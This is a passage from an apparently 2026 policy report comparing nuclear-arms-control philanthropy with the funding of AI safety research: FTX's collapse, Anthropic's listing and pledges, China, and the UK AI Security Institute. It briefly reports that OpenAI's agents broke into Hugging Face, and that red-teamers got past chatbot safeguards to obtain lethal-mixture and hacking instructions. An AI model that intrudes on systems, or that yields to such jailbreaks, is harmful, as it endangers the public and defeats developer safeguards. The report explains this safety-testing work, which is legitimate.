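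On 8 August 1986, a month after the team reached Kazakhstan, the House of Representatives voted to cut off funding for a year for almost all nuclear tests above one kiloton. NRDC reported that moderate members had taken the project as a sign that Soviet attitudes to verification were changing. But the campaign for the vote had begun earlier. In *Christopher Paine Oral History*, Paine recalls that he and other congressional staff chose nuclear testing as their target in early 1986, before there was any agreement in Moscow. They were drawing on a popular movement whose 1982 rally in New York had attracted about a million people. The project probably helped to win votes for a measure that already had supporters.

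Negotiators dropped the House measure just before Reagan met Gorbachev in Iceland that October, so it never became law. Congress forced a halt to American testing only in 1992, after the Soviet Union had dissolved. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty followed in 1996 but has still not entered into force. Too much else happened in between to give the six instruments NRDC and its partners installed much credit for the halt or the treaty.

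Scientists may have had more influence in Moscow, where they had to persuade far fewer people. *The paradox of state strength* (2009), a study of Russian and Soviet security policy, finds that an international community of disarmament advocates had considerable influence on Soviet nuclear testing policy. When power there became less centralised after 1989, the advocates could work more freely but achieved less.

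### Why governments took over verification

In April 1988 the US government began paying for the American side of the seismic work in the Soviet Union, with money Congress added to the Pentagon's DARPA budget. The same University of California scientists still did much of the work, but for a partnership between a university consortium and the US Geological Survey. Public money had replaced private money, as NRDC had hoped. The group had described itself as an "honest broker" and had offered from the start to hand the project over.

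Cost was one reason. By July 1990 the programme had four of a hoped-for 19 stations in operation. Foundations could not promise to maintain such a network indefinitely, just as they could not for the national record of violent deaths. But the sums were small by government standards. Cochran told the Senate committee that setting up the whole network and running it for a year cost less than a single CORRTEX measurement in the Soviet Union.

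A more important reason was that NRDC worked by invitation. According to Cochran, Velikhov, who had arranged the project, never got all the permissions he needed. Officials in Moscow could have changed their minds and closed the stations. NRDC also had little to offer the Soviets in return, since it could not even get their scientists visas to visit Nevada. Under a treaty, each government gives the other the right to measure its tests and expects the same right in exchange.

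Governments also held the information needed to make the measurements accurate. To convert the size of a seismic wave into a yield, scientists need recordings of several explosions of known yield. In connection with the 1988 experiment, the Soviet government told the Americans the yields of five earlier tests. These and other known explosions, together with recordings from stations inside the Soviet Union, reduced the uncertainty to about 15%. Although the Soviets did not object to releasing the five figures, the US administration kept them classified, so independent scientists could not use them to improve or check the method.

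NRDC ran into the same problem when it tried to move from monitoring nuclear tests to verifying the dismantlement of warheads. In December 1991 it went to Kyiv with a plan for Americans and Russians to verify jointly that the warheads left in Ukraine had been dismantled. Cochran recalls that a Soviet general refused to cooperate unless the US government was directly involved. American officials did not want to let Russians near US warheads in return, and the plan failed. The physicists had worked out how to check the material without revealing a bomb's design, but only governments could give them access to the sites where the warheads were kept.

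### The Harvard study and the Nunn-Lugar Act

A failed coup against Gorbachev in August 1991 raised fears that the Soviet Union might break up and lose control of about 27,000 nuclear weapons, and that winter Congress agreed to help secure them. Researchers at Harvard had been studying this danger with Carnegie's support, as part of a wider project with Stanford University and the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank. In 1989 MacArthur had awarded Brookings $5 million over five years.

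The Harvard findings appeared in November. Carter, Miller and colleagues (1991), in *Soviet Nuclear Fission*, examined how the Soviet system for controlling nuclear weapons could fail and recommended an American programme to help make them safe. Congress acted within weeks, on the dates that Soskis compiled from several accounts:

| Date in 1991 | Event |
|---|---|
| Late October | Viktor Mikhailov, a Soviet deputy minister, asks senators for help with storing and dismantling weapons |
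| About 13 November | Senator Sam Nunn and Representative Les Aspin, both Democrats, withdraw an aid proposal that lacks support |
| 19 November | Ashton Carter of Harvard briefs Nunn and the Republican senator Richard Lugar |
| 21 November | Carter repeats the briefing at a breakfast for 16 senators |
| 25 November | The Senate approves the Nunn-Lugar amendment by 86 votes to 8 |
| 12 December | President George H. W. Bush signs it |

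The law let the Pentagon spend up to $500 million on securing and destroying Soviet weapons. David Hamburg, Carnegie's president, had brought Carter and the senators together for the first briefing, and Carter stayed afterwards to draft the legislation with their staff. Nunn and Lugar later said they had never seen the Senate change its mind so abruptly.

Several things besides the Harvard study changed in the two weeks between the failure of the Nunn-Aspin proposal and Nunn's success with a similar measure. These changes weaken accounts that treat the two attempts as a kind of controlled experiment, in which Nunn failed without the study and succeeded with it. Lugar's support made the plan bipartisan, and its sponsors moved the emphasis from humanitarian aid, which many members disliked, to American security. Soviet officials had also been warning senators in person that they needed help,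 and Lugar later suggested that warnings from Russian leaders had prompted the law.

Nunn visited Gorbachev in Moscow after the coup and came home convinced, independently of the Harvard study, that the United States should help the Soviets keep control of their weapons. When Carter gave his briefing, the senators' staff were already working on a similar plan. Soskis concludes that Nunn might have passed such a law without the study, but almost certainly not as fast. This seems fair, because Carter's team gave the senators a detailed account of the danger and a set of recommendations when Congress was about to go home for the year.

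The Soviet warnings were also partly connected to nongovernmental work. Mikhailov was in Washington that October for a workshop organised by NRDC and the Federation of American Scientists, and NRDC staff took him to meet members of Congress. The private groups had spent five years getting to know Soviet scientists and officials, and could introduce them to senators when the need suddenly arose.

After the law passed, Carnegie paid for Nunn, Lugar and two other senators to visit Russia and Ukraine in March 1992. Congress then extended the programme to cover housing for former missile officers and the conversion of arms factories. Two of the researchers, William Perry of Stanford and Carter, later ran the programme at the Pentagon, Perry as defence secretary and Carter as one of his assistant secretaries.

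The foundations paid for research, meetings and travel, and the government paid for the rest. By Lugar's count, the programme had dismantled or eliminated 7,514 nuclear warheads and 768 intercontinental missiles by December 2009. The law initially authorised a hundred times as much money as MacArthur granted to Brookings, and private donors could not have sent contractors to move Russian warheads no matter how much they gave.

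### MacArthur's departure

MacArthur funded nuclear security from the 1980s until 2023. It estimated that it supplied about 45% of philanthropic money for independent groups working on nuclear issues, most of them American. This is a smaller share than Coefficient Giving's in AI safety, but large enough that no other donor could easily replace MacArthur.

The MacArthur Foundation announced in February 2021 that it would stop funding nuclear work once a last round of grants ended in 2023, according to its *$21 million to support a stronger more diverse nuclear field*. Its grantees had almost three years to prepare, far more than AI safety groups had when the cryptocurrency exchange FTX collapsed in 2022.

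MacArthur attributed the decision to its own rules for giving. Since 2015 it had concentrated on a few "big bets", each with a time limit and a midpoint review. Valerie Chang, who led the nuclear programme, said in Inside Philanthropy's *How MacArthur Is Winding Down 40 Years of Nuclear Security Funding* that the foundation had based its decision on that review. The consultancy ORS Impact had completed an evaluation of the programme in September 2020, five months before the announcement. Under such rules, a foundation can end a programme because it doubts the goal is achievable, even if it thinks the danger is as serious as ever.

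The final grants came to more than $30 million. The MacArthur Foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone Evaluation and Learning Synthesis* lists four aims: bringing new people into the field, questioning established theories, studying the security risks of expanding nuclear power, and preserving the organisations on which the field most depended. Only the last aim was mainly about helping existing groups survive MacArthur's departure. Nine recipients of the last 14 grants were to use the money for diversity and new voices, according to the foundation's *Nuclear Challenges Capstone’s Final Grantees*. This may have been good for the field in the long run, but newcomers who joined research groups in 2022 would still need funding for their salaries in 2024.

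The evaluation that MacArthur commissioned found that many core organisations had made progress on funding and financial instability, but that the foundation had ended the programme at a "sensitive moment", with global risks rising. "Progress" is a modest claim, and the consultants who made it were hired by MacArthur. Grantees gave a gloomier account in Inside Philanthropy's *MacArthur’s Big Bets Are Winding Down*. MacArthur closed four of its big programmes within a few years, and grantees said the nuclear field faced the most acute difficulties, partly because it had so few other donors. They also praised MacArthur's staff for helping them look for new money. None of these sources gives a count of jobs lost, so the effect on staff is unclear.

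In the clearest estimate of the missing money, made before MacArthur's last grants ran out, Toma (2022) expected a gap of about $5 million a year after 2023, even counting new donors such as Longview Philanthropy. MacArthur's final grants had averaged very roughly $10 million a year, so new and existing donors might have been on course to replace about half. Toma also warned that filling the gap would not be enough, because the field had been short of money before MacArthur left, and that small, restricted grants are a poor substitute for large multi-year ones.

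There appears to be no public total for 2025 or 2026 showing whether other donors have closed the gap. Five million dollars a year is not much for today's largest philanthropists, so if nuclear researchers are still short of money, it is probably because few wealthy donors have chosen their subject. The seismic stations stopped depending on donors in 1988, when Congress began to pay for them, but research groups outside government have to find another foundation each time one leaves.

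## The FTX collapse of 2022 and the reliance on AI fortunes in 2026

The MacArthur Foundation gave nuclear researchers almost three years' warning, but the FTX Future Fund closed without notice in November 2022, nine months after it opened. The cryptocurrency exchange that financed it had gone bankrupt. AI safety groups lost money they were counting on, and some returned money they had already received. The field has since attracted much richer donors, but most of the largest depend on the value of a few AI companies, so a crash in the industry could reduce their giving all at once.

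### The nine months of the Future Fund

FTX's founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a leading backer of effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct donations where they will do the most good. Many of its members consider advanced AI a serious threat to humanity. In February 2022 Bankman-Fried's foundation launched the Future Fund to support projects that could improve humanity's long-term prospects, including AI safety projects.

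Fortune (2022) reported that the Future Fund planned to give at least $100 million in its first year, and possibly as much as $1 billion. Even the lower figure was about twice what Open Philanthropy spent on AI safety in 2023, though the fund also gave to other causes. One of its larger awards, $10 million, went to HelixNano, a startup working on a COVID vaccine.

On 1 September the fund said it had awarded $160 million so far. *Future Fund*, an entry on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a total of about $100 million. The lower figure may leave out money that the fund promised but never paid, or its investments in companies. By either count, the five people who ran the fund were committing money very quickly.

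In November 2022, customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, but FTX could not pay them because it had passed billions of dollars of their money to Bankman-Fried's trading firm. The Future Fund's staff resigned on 10 November, warning that the fund would probably be unable to honour many of its grants. FTX filed for bankruptcy the next day, and Bankman-Fried later received a 25-year prison sentence for fraud.

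Donors usually pay a multi-year grant in instalments, so a group can lose most of a grant it has already announced. The news organisation ProPublica expected instalments in April 2023 and April 2024 from another Bankman-Fried foundation, Building a Stronger Future. Fortune reported that both were on hold, and ProPublica's leaders told staff they would find the money elsewhere. An established newsroom with many donors could reasonably promise that, but a new AI safety group started with FTX money might have had no other donor to ask.

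### Repayments and rescues

Groups that had already received their money could also lose it. American bankruptcy law lets those winding up a failed company, known as its estate, reclaim many of the payments it made in the two years before it failed. Unlike a supplier, a charity usually can't defend itself by saying that it provided goods in return, so it may have to repay a gift even if it knew nothing of the fraud and has already spent the money on salaries.

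The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit founded by Paul Christiano, who later joined CAISI, decided to return its grant because it thought the money belonged to FTX's customers and creditors. Effective Ventures, then the legal home of the Centre for Effective Altruism and several related charities, agreed to pay FTX's bankruptcy estate as much as it had received from FTX in 2022. The estate also sought records of FTX's payments from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group in San Francisco that had received FTX money. Groups could not safely spend the rest of their grants until they knew how much they owed.

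Open Philanthropy invited applications from groups that had lost FTX money, but it also paused most new commitments in this area while it reconsidered which projects it could still afford. No public figure appears to show how much of the loss other donors covered. The field survived, and Open Philanthropy's giving to it soon grew well beyond the 2022 level. The collapse probably did the most harm to people who had left other jobs to start safety projects while money seemed plentiful, and who then had to compete with established groups for the remaining funds.

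FTX had also bought a large stake in Anthropic. FTX's estate sold the shares in 2024 to repay creditors, when Anthropic was worth around $20 billion. The company is now worth more than fifty times as much, and its shares are the basis of the next wave of AI safety funding.

### Whose wealth depends on AI

Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, made his money at Facebook, now Meta, which is spending heavily on AI. He was also an early investor in Anthropic. Jaan Tallinn led Anthropic's first big funding round in 2021 and had earlier invested in DeepMind, the British laboratory that Google bought. There appears to be no public figure for how much of either man's wealth is now in AI company shares. Austin Chen, who knows the field's donors well as a co-founder of Manifund, suspects that both are heavily exposed (*Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, 2026).

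The OpenAI Foundation's position is clearer and less diversified, because its fortune is in OpenAI itself. OpenAI has not yet listed on a stock exchange, so the foundation can't simply sell some of its shares on the market to spread its risk.

Anthropic's founders, its staff and the company have promised more than any of these donors has given so far. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) sets out the terms. The company has put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund. About half of its employees have joined a programme for pledging shares to charity, and Anthropic adds three shares for each one pledged by longer-serving staff and one for each pledged by newer staff. Its seven founders say they will give away 80% of their shares. The table values all these promises at $83 a share, the price at which Anthropic listed. Its figures for the employees' pledges and the company's match are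 estimates by the news site TechCrunch, scaled down from $95 a share.

| Promise | Value at $83 a share | When the money can move |
|---|---|---|
| Public Benefit Fund | $70bn | No timetable announced |
| Employees' pledges | about $20bn | Mostly from spring 2027 |
| Company match | about $46bn | Depends on the employees' gifts |
| Founders' pledges | $112bn | Partly from spring 2027, the rest by late 2027 |

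The total is nearly $250 billion, but the founders can withdraw their part. Anthropic's listing documents call the founders' pledges "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent and do not specify the timing, amounts or recipients.

### The Anthropic listing

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each on 18 November 2026, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The sale raised $81 billion, more than any previous stock market listing, and the shares ended their first day at about $97, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic shares jump 17% after record Wall Street listing* (2026). The sale price valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, including shares that employees and others have a right to receive later.

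According to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter* (2026), the price reached a high of $115.10 on the first day, fell to a low of $73.85 on 25 November and closed at $91.88 on 27 November. Leaving out the founders, the promises in the table were worth about $189 billion at the high and $121 billion at the low. This paper loss to charities of $68 billion in six days came from the fall in price, not from donors changing their minds.

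Most existing shareholders agreed to a lock-up, so they can't yet sell the bulk of their shares. The lock-up lasts up to 180 days after the listing for most of them, and up to 365 days for the founders and anyone with more than 0.5% of the company. Employees other than the founders could sell up to 10% of their holdings from the first day, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026), and up to 303 million more shares may be released from the lock-up on 15 December. But many employees can neither sell nor give away most of their shares until next spring, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

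AI safety researchers have therefore seen little of this wealth so far. Canelakes lists the gifts Anthropic has already committed to, including $50 million for charities in the San Francisco area, $200 million to study and address AI's effects on jobs, and $150 million for a scheme that places young workers at nonprofits to help those organisations use AI. None of these pays for AI safety research. Another $40 million went to Public First Action, which campaigns for AI safeguards, but this is political spending.

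Even after the lock-up, the money may arrive slowly. Employees can put shares into a donor-advised fund, an account that gives them an immediate tax deduction but has no deadline for passing the money to a working charity. Someone also has to find and assess projects, and Hazell (2026) estimates in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker* that only 30 to 60 people in the world do this for AI safety. The careers organisation 80,000 Hours warns in *Grantmaking for AI safety* that much of the new money might take years to spend because of this shortage. 80,000 Hours gets most of its own money from Coefficient Giving, which is trying to hire grantmakers, though Coefficient's account of its own staff shortage supports the warning.

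Coefficient is encouraging new groups to form. Its Project Tailwind offers founders up to $2 million to develop an idea for an AI safety organisation and up to $20 million to build it, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 451*. Coefficient is much less likely to collapse suddenly than FTX was. But a group that grows to fifty people on a seed grant will need another large donation within a few years, and may be relying on Anthropic's employees for it.

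### The $40 billion projection

In September 2026 Alexander Berger, Coefficient's chief executive, told the news site Semafor that AI wealth could add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy. He said this was four or five times what the Gates Foundation spends. Stan notes that the figure came from a model and depended on both Anthropic and OpenAI going public as planned. By the end of November only Anthropic had done so.

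Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe had reached a similar figure in May, at least $37 billion a year. She was estimating what donors intend to give, and intentions in this industry do not reliably predict giving. Benjamin Soskis, the historian who studied the foundations behind the Nunn-Lugar Act, told the Associated Press that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe". But he expects AI donors to feel more urgency than earlier donors did, because they see great danger and great promise in the technology.

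The $40 billion would also be split among all causes, from malaria to animal welfare. If AI safety received a twentieth of it, the field would get $2 billion a year, slightly more than Manifund's funders expect to give in 2026. If donors preferred global health, safety researchers could see little change in their funding.

### What an 80% fall would do

Chen asks how likely it is that Anthropic, OpenAI and the other leading AI companies will lose about 80% of their value or revenue within two years. One commenter on his questions reported getting an estimate of 10% from Claude, Anthropic's model, but would have guessed higher. Nobody has a good basis for such a number, but the Nasdaq index lost more than three-quarters of its value between 2000 and 2002, and some companies lost more.

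Leopold Aschenbrenner, one of the five people who ran FTX's Future Fund, now has a hedge fund called Situational Awareness that invests in AI. It lost 65% in the third quarter of 2026, IBTimes UK reports, partly because it had borrowed to increase its bets. The fund was still well up for the year because it had gained 439% in the first half, but a charity that had budgeted around its June value would have been in trouble by September.

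Suppose a hypothetical funder owns $10 billion of AI shares and keeps a separate reserve of $1 billion in cash. Each year it gives away 5% of the value of its shares, roughly the minimum that American law requires of a private foundation.

| | Before the crash | After an 80% fall |
|---|---|---|
| AI shares | $10bn | $2bn |
| Cash reserve | $1bn | $1bn |
| Grants at 5% of the shares | $500m a year | $100m a year |
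| Shortfall against the old grants | none | $400m a year |

The reserve can cover the shortfall for two and a half years. The funder then has to cut its grants by 80% or sell shares at the low price. If it keeps giving $500 million a year and the shares never recover, it will run out of money in six years. A funder with no reserve would face the same choice in the first year.

Existing commitments make this harder. If the funder had signed three-year grants for the full $500 million a year just before the crash, it would owe $1.5 billion. The reserve and three years of grant spending at the new rate would cover only about $1.3 billion, so it would have to sell extra shares to pay the rest and would have nothing for new applicants. Multi-year grants, such as Coefficient's to Epoch AI and Redwood Research, give researchers security but commit the donor to spending money it may not have later.

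A funder can protect itself against a fall in AI shares by selling them early and buying other assets. It then misses out on further gains if the shares keep rising, which a donor who believes that AI will transform the economy will expect. The people most worried about AI may share that belief and so be the least willing to diversify.

If only one donor were in trouble, others could help, as Open Philanthropy did after FTX collapsed. A crash across the AI industry would leave fewer donors able to help, because it would hit Coefficient, Tallinn, the OpenAI Foundation and Anthropic's staff at the same time. Companies might also cut their own safety teams and donate less computing power. One commenter said some Anthropic employees believe a slowdown in AI would bring down the whole economy. If it did, governments would have less tax revenue to replace the lost grants.

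Another commenter suggested that this might not matter much, because money for AI safety is worth less in a world where AI has stalled. That would be true if share prices fell because the models had stopped improving. But prices could also fall because cheap open models took Anthropic's customers, which Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype* lists among investors' worries. Chen's own example is that the government might shut Anthropic down in favour of a rival's model. In either case, AI would continue to advance while the money to study its dangers ran out.

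An AI crash would still be less damaging than the collapse of FTX in some ways. Donors would keep a fifth of their money instead of none, and grantees would not normally have to repay grants they had already received. Researchers' salaries might also fall if companies stopped competing to hire them, so each remaining dollar would fund more research.

### Can AI money pay for scrutiny of AI companies?

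When OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, Redwood Research was one of the two outside groups OpenAI brought in to investigate. Redwood relies on funding from Coefficient Giving, whose future depends partly on AI share prices. Stan argues that independent scrutiny of frontier AI is becoming "a derivative of frontier AI valuations", meaning the investigators' budgets will rise and fall with the valuations of the companies they investigate.

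Some critics worry more about bias than about the size of the budgets. A donor who grows richer when Anthropic succeeds has a reason to avoid funding research that might justify stopping the company. People who made their fortunes at Anthropic may also sincerely prefer technical work on making models safer to campaigns for a ban, because most of them believe that a careful company should build advanced AI. The Joyce Foundation's choice of grants raised the same problem in gun research.

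Funders' investments could also bias research in favour of one company over another. Moskovitz invested in Anthropic while his money supported Redwood, and a finding that damages OpenAI may help Anthropic. There is no evidence that this affected Redwood's findings, but OpenAI could use the connection to dismiss a report it disliked.

Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, moved their Anthropic stake into a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it themselves, a spokesperson told The New York Times. This addresses personal gain, which was probably the smaller problem for a couple already giving away most of their fortune. If the nonprofit uses the stake for grants, a higher Anthropic share price still means more money for the causes they care about. And because they have not named the nonprofit, outsiders can't check when it will sell the shares or who decides.

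Coefficient's rule of giving AI company shares to a malaria charity goes further, and Astralis goes further still by refusing money from major AI companies and their employees. But it expects to raise only around a twentieth of what the field's funders expect to give this year. If every funder followed Astralis's rule, researchers would be more independent, but the field could support far fewer of them.

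Anthropic's Public Benefit Fund has the most obvious conflict of interest. The company owns the fund outright and has not yet explained in detail how it will be governed. A researcher who applied to the fund for work criticising Claude would be asking Anthropic to pay for it. The company could reduce the conflict by giving the money to an outside body that chooses the projects, as Arnold Ventures did with RAND, and by agreeing not to see results before publication.

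### Attacks on the donors

These donors face political attacks from opposite directions. David Sacks, who had used Weiss-Blatt's count of AI safety funding to attack the field, also accused Anthropic in October 2025 of using fear to get regulation that would benefit it and hurt startups. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the company agreed with much of the administration's AI policy and that the California safety law it had supported spared smaller companies. When Anthropic listed on the stock market, Amodei promised that it would "not bend to either business or political pressure".

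Some safety advocates think the donors are too close to the industry. In the week of the listing, an open letter condemned Anthropic's "reckless attempt to amass power in the name of greater good", Hindustan Times reports. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who resigned from the company in September, joined a protest outside its headquarters calling for a ban on self-improving AI. Groups that share this view may refuse Anthropic's money, or lose supporters if they take it.

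For years, people within effective altruism made similar criticisms of Open Philanthropy. Luke Muehlhauser, one of its senior AI grantmakers, who posts as lukeprog, replied that most concrete progress on the worst AI risks came from dozens of people working for years "mostly behind-the-scenes". His examples include government safety institutes, export controls on chips and companies' safety policies. He wrote that public argument may be necessary but is far from enough.

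That is a reasonable defence of quiet work, and several of his examples did affect policy. It is less reassuring to a politician who already suspects that a few billionaires are steering AI policy out of sight. Louder campaigning faces funding restrictions. American private foundations may not support election candidates, and Astral Codex Ten points out that some partisan groups can't accept certain kinds of institutional money and need small donors instead.

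A hostile government can also reduce the donors' wealth. Now that Anthropic is a listed company, another order like the 2026 export controls on its models would probably lower its share price and the value of its employees' pledges. A government could therefore cut its own safety programme and, through an unrelated dispute with one company, reduce the private funding that might have replaced it.

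### China, where private donors are almost absent

The newsletter ChinaTalk argues that a lack of money is the main constraint on China's independent AI safety groups, and that the usual explanation, indifference to AI risk, is too simple. Its author, who lived in Beijing, met ambitious people who wanted to work on AI safety full-time, but found few jobs for them outside poorly funded doctoral programmes and a handful of other posts.

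Forbes counts 539 billionaires in China, worth $2.2 trillion in total, and 989 in the United States, worth $8.4 trillion. Chinese charities received about $21 billion in donations in 2023, while American charities received $557 billion. American billionaires are about four times as rich in total, but American giving was 27 times as large, so the difference in wealth explains only a small part of the gap.

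The Charity Law of 2016 explains some of the rest. It gave charities a clear legal status and tax incentives, but required them to register, disclose their finances and accept government supervision. Article 4 puts all charity work under the leadership of the Communist Party. The government wanted private money to help pay for schools, hospitals and poverty relief, but did not want charities to set their own political agenda. Donors have followed these priorities, giving 37% of donations to health, 25% to education and about 10% to scientific research in 2023.

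Companies supplied 77% of Chinese donations in 2023, whereas individuals supplied 67% of American ones. A company that needs the government's goodwill has little reason to back an unfamiliar cause that officials have not approved. AI safety in the West began with a few individuals, such as Tallinn and Moskovitz, who could ignore what others thought of the subject. Besides the legal obstacles, scandals have also made many Chinese people wary of charities.

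Foreign donors can't easily fill the gap. Under the Overseas NGO Law, also from 2016, a foreign nonprofit must register an office in China or work through an approved Chinese partner, and the public security authorities oversee the system. Shawn Shieh, a researcher at the British charity ODI, found that in the years after the law, many Chinese nonprofits went from getting 80–90% of their money abroad to getting 80–90% of it at home. According to ChinaTalk, the government would be unlikely to let Western donors fund Chinese organisations on a large scale, even if it came to share their worries about AI.

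Most Chinese work on AI safety therefore takes place in state institutions with other priorities. The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence also trains its own models. The Shanghai AI Lab has a dedicated safety programme and accounts for about a tenth of the papers in one database of Chinese research on frontier AI safety, but it also develops powerful models. Its director, Zhou Bowen, chairs the working group that writes China's AI safety standards, so the lab's research may influence regulation more directly than research at most Western laboratories.

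State funding protects Chinese safety researchers from a fall in AI share prices, but leaves them dependent on what officials consider important. In the United States, a young researcher can join a small nonprofit and spend years on an idea that neither the government nor any AI company takes seriously. CnAISDA, China's counterpart to the Western safety institutes, began in February 2025 as a network of people who already worked at Tsinghua University, the Beijing academy and similar bodies, with no budget or staff of its own. If those employers moved them to other work, China has no foundation comparable to Coefficient Giving that could hire them to continue.

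## The UK AI Security Institute and its privately supported research fund

UK AISI is far better resourced than its Chinese counterpart, with £66 million a year and more than 100 technical staff. In October 2026 the government announced another £120 million for it. UK AISI also runs the Alignment Project, a £27 million research fund supported by governments, AI companies and philanthropists. It has therefore kept its public money and attracted private money as well. But in the summer of 2026 its chief scientist and some of his colleagues launched a nonprofit in California, which soon won a private grant more than four times the size of the Alignment Project.

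### Budget and legal standing

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology published the institute's founding document, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute*, in 2023, and the institute is still part of that department. It is a research organisation, not a regulator. It tests unreleased models by agreement with companies and can't order them to delay a release.

The UK AI Security Institute has a budget of £66 million a year, or about $88 million. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) puts the budget of its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), at about an eighth of that. Transformer gives a lower ratio, almost six to one, mainly because it counts a federal loan as part of CAISI's funding.

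The extra £120 million is for testing new AI systems, research and developing technical standards, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If spread over three years, it would raise the institute's budget by about 60%. In *Budget Bytes* (2026), the technology trade association techUK welcomes the money, which it says it had requested, and calls the institute one of Britain's most credible contributions to AI internationally.

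AISI also has priority access to public computing facilities worth more than £1.5 billion. Thorough tests use a lot of computing power because a model attempting a cyberattack may need many steps and several fresh starts. If testers stop early to save money, a model that was about to succeed will look harmless. MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026) reports the institute's conclusion that "the most informative evaluations may be expensive". A small nonprofit could therefore run a test honestly and still publish a falsely reassuring result.

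### What the testers find, and who hears about it

Some of the institute's staff form a red team, which attacks AI systems to find weaknesses before criminals do. Developers train their models to refuse dangerous requests and add filters to catch what the training misses. The red team tries to get past both. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes a session in which a model eventually gave instructions for making a lethal mixture at home. The team also got past the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours and obtained hacking advice.

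A skilled team needed six hours, so an amateur might take far longer or give up, but an experienced criminal could also spare that time. A developer can use the figure to check whether its next version is harder to break. The red team sends its findings to the companies, which try to fix the problems and report back. The team's leader, Xander Davies, does not claim that the companies always succeed.

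Geoffrey Irving, the institute's chief scientist, writes in *Reflections on AISI* that when the institute began studying how to contain a misbehaving model, no developer had any control measures for the researchers to attack. They therefore ran games in which one side simulated the defences and the other attacked them. OpenAI and Anthropic have since introduced monitoring as a control measure. Irving does not say that the institute's work caused this, and the companies' own researchers were also working on control.

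The institute can also take its findings directly to ministers. On 30 November 2026 it published *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*, by its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026). Burnham quoted the letter to a parliamentary committee the same day. The directors believed, with great uncertainty, that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They also found "no reliable evidence" that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026).

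Few outside researchers could expect the head of a government to present their conclusions to Parliament within a day. But the letter has not yet led to binding rules. Burnham wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to sign an agreement on AI at its November 2027 summit, though he conceded that the world could not wait that long to act. He will also need the support of the United States, whose president has dismissed the need for international guardrails.

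### Which advantages come from being in government

Irving writes that the institute's work is sometimes good because it is part of the government, and sometimes because it is an independent research organisation "full of talented people". If a government closed such an institute, private donors would have a much better chance of replacing its independent research than its role in government.

Much of the institute's influence on officials comes from working alongside them. Irving recalls that within days of his arrival, colleagues asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul Commitments, the voluntary safety promises AI companies made in 2024. He also cites the wide attention that the institute's results on Anthropic's Mythos model received in the British and other governments. He says much of the institute's other influence is out of public view, so outsiders have to rely on his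 account of it.

The institute also benefits from its links with the security services. Adam Beaumont, its interim director in mid-2026, had been chief AI officer at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency.

AISI's most important tests depend on the companies' goodwill. AISI says that working closely with developers gives it access to leading models before release and lets it support the companies' safety decisions. Being part of the government probably helps it get this access, but a company that disliked a finding could withhold its next model, leaving the institute able to test only what the public can use.

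Some of the institute's work would remain usable if the institute closed. It has released Inspect, its software for running evaluations, for anyone to use and adapt, so a nonprofit could already run the same tests on any model it could obtain.

### How the Alignment Project chooses research

The institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 (AISI, *Announcing the Alignment Project*, 2025). New partners later added £12 million. OpenAI gave £5.6 million of this, about a fifth of the fund's present total.

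The backers are a mixture of public bodies, companies and donors:

| Type of backer | At the launch | Joined later |
|---|---|---|
| Governments and research agencies | Canadian AI Safety Institute, CIFAR, UK Research and Innovation, ARIA | Australia's AI Safety Institute |
| Technology companies | Amazon Web Services, Anthropic | OpenAI, Microsoft |
| Philanthropies and investors | Schmidt Sciences, Halcyon Futures, Safe AI Fund | AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures, Renaissance Philanthropy |

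ARIA is a British public agency that funds ambitious research. AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* gives a separate figure only for OpenAI's contribution, so outsiders can't work out from it how much of the £27 million is private.

The first round received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The institute assessed each one for relevance, feasibility, originality, practical use and the team's ability, and shortlisted 101. Its staff helped the shortlisted applicants improve their plans and budgets, then expert reviewers and a moderation board judged the full proposals. They chose 60 projects in eight countries for grants of between £50,000 and £1 million. About one application in 13 succeeded, so the fund could probably have spent more on good projects.

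The projects are varied. In one, LawZero, a nonprofit founded by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, is building a system called Scientist AI. One part proposes hypotheses and another checks them, and the two communicate in ordinary language so that people can follow the reasoning. LawZero trains the checker to pursue as few goals of its own as possible, to reduce the risk that it will deceive its users.

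The economists Dirk Bergemann at Yale and Stephen Morris at MIT are applying the theory of incentives to AI. One question they are studying is whether deliberately making a system forget could improve its behaviour, an option that designers of human institutions don't have. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli at Stanford are working on the training process. A neural network can reach many solutions that perform equally well in training, and engineers can't predict which one they will get. The Stanford method is designed to reach solutions with known probabilities, which might eventually let engineers steer training towards safer ones.

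The institute said applications for a second round would open in summer 2026, but there appears to be no public confirmation that they did.

### Should developers pay for this research?

OpenAI and Anthropic are paying for research on problems in their own products, which gives them an interest in the results. OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment* says that no single organisation can make advanced AI safe and that the company wants to support ideas that researchers can pursue outside the leading laboratories. OpenAI's engineers may also be able to use what the researchers discover.

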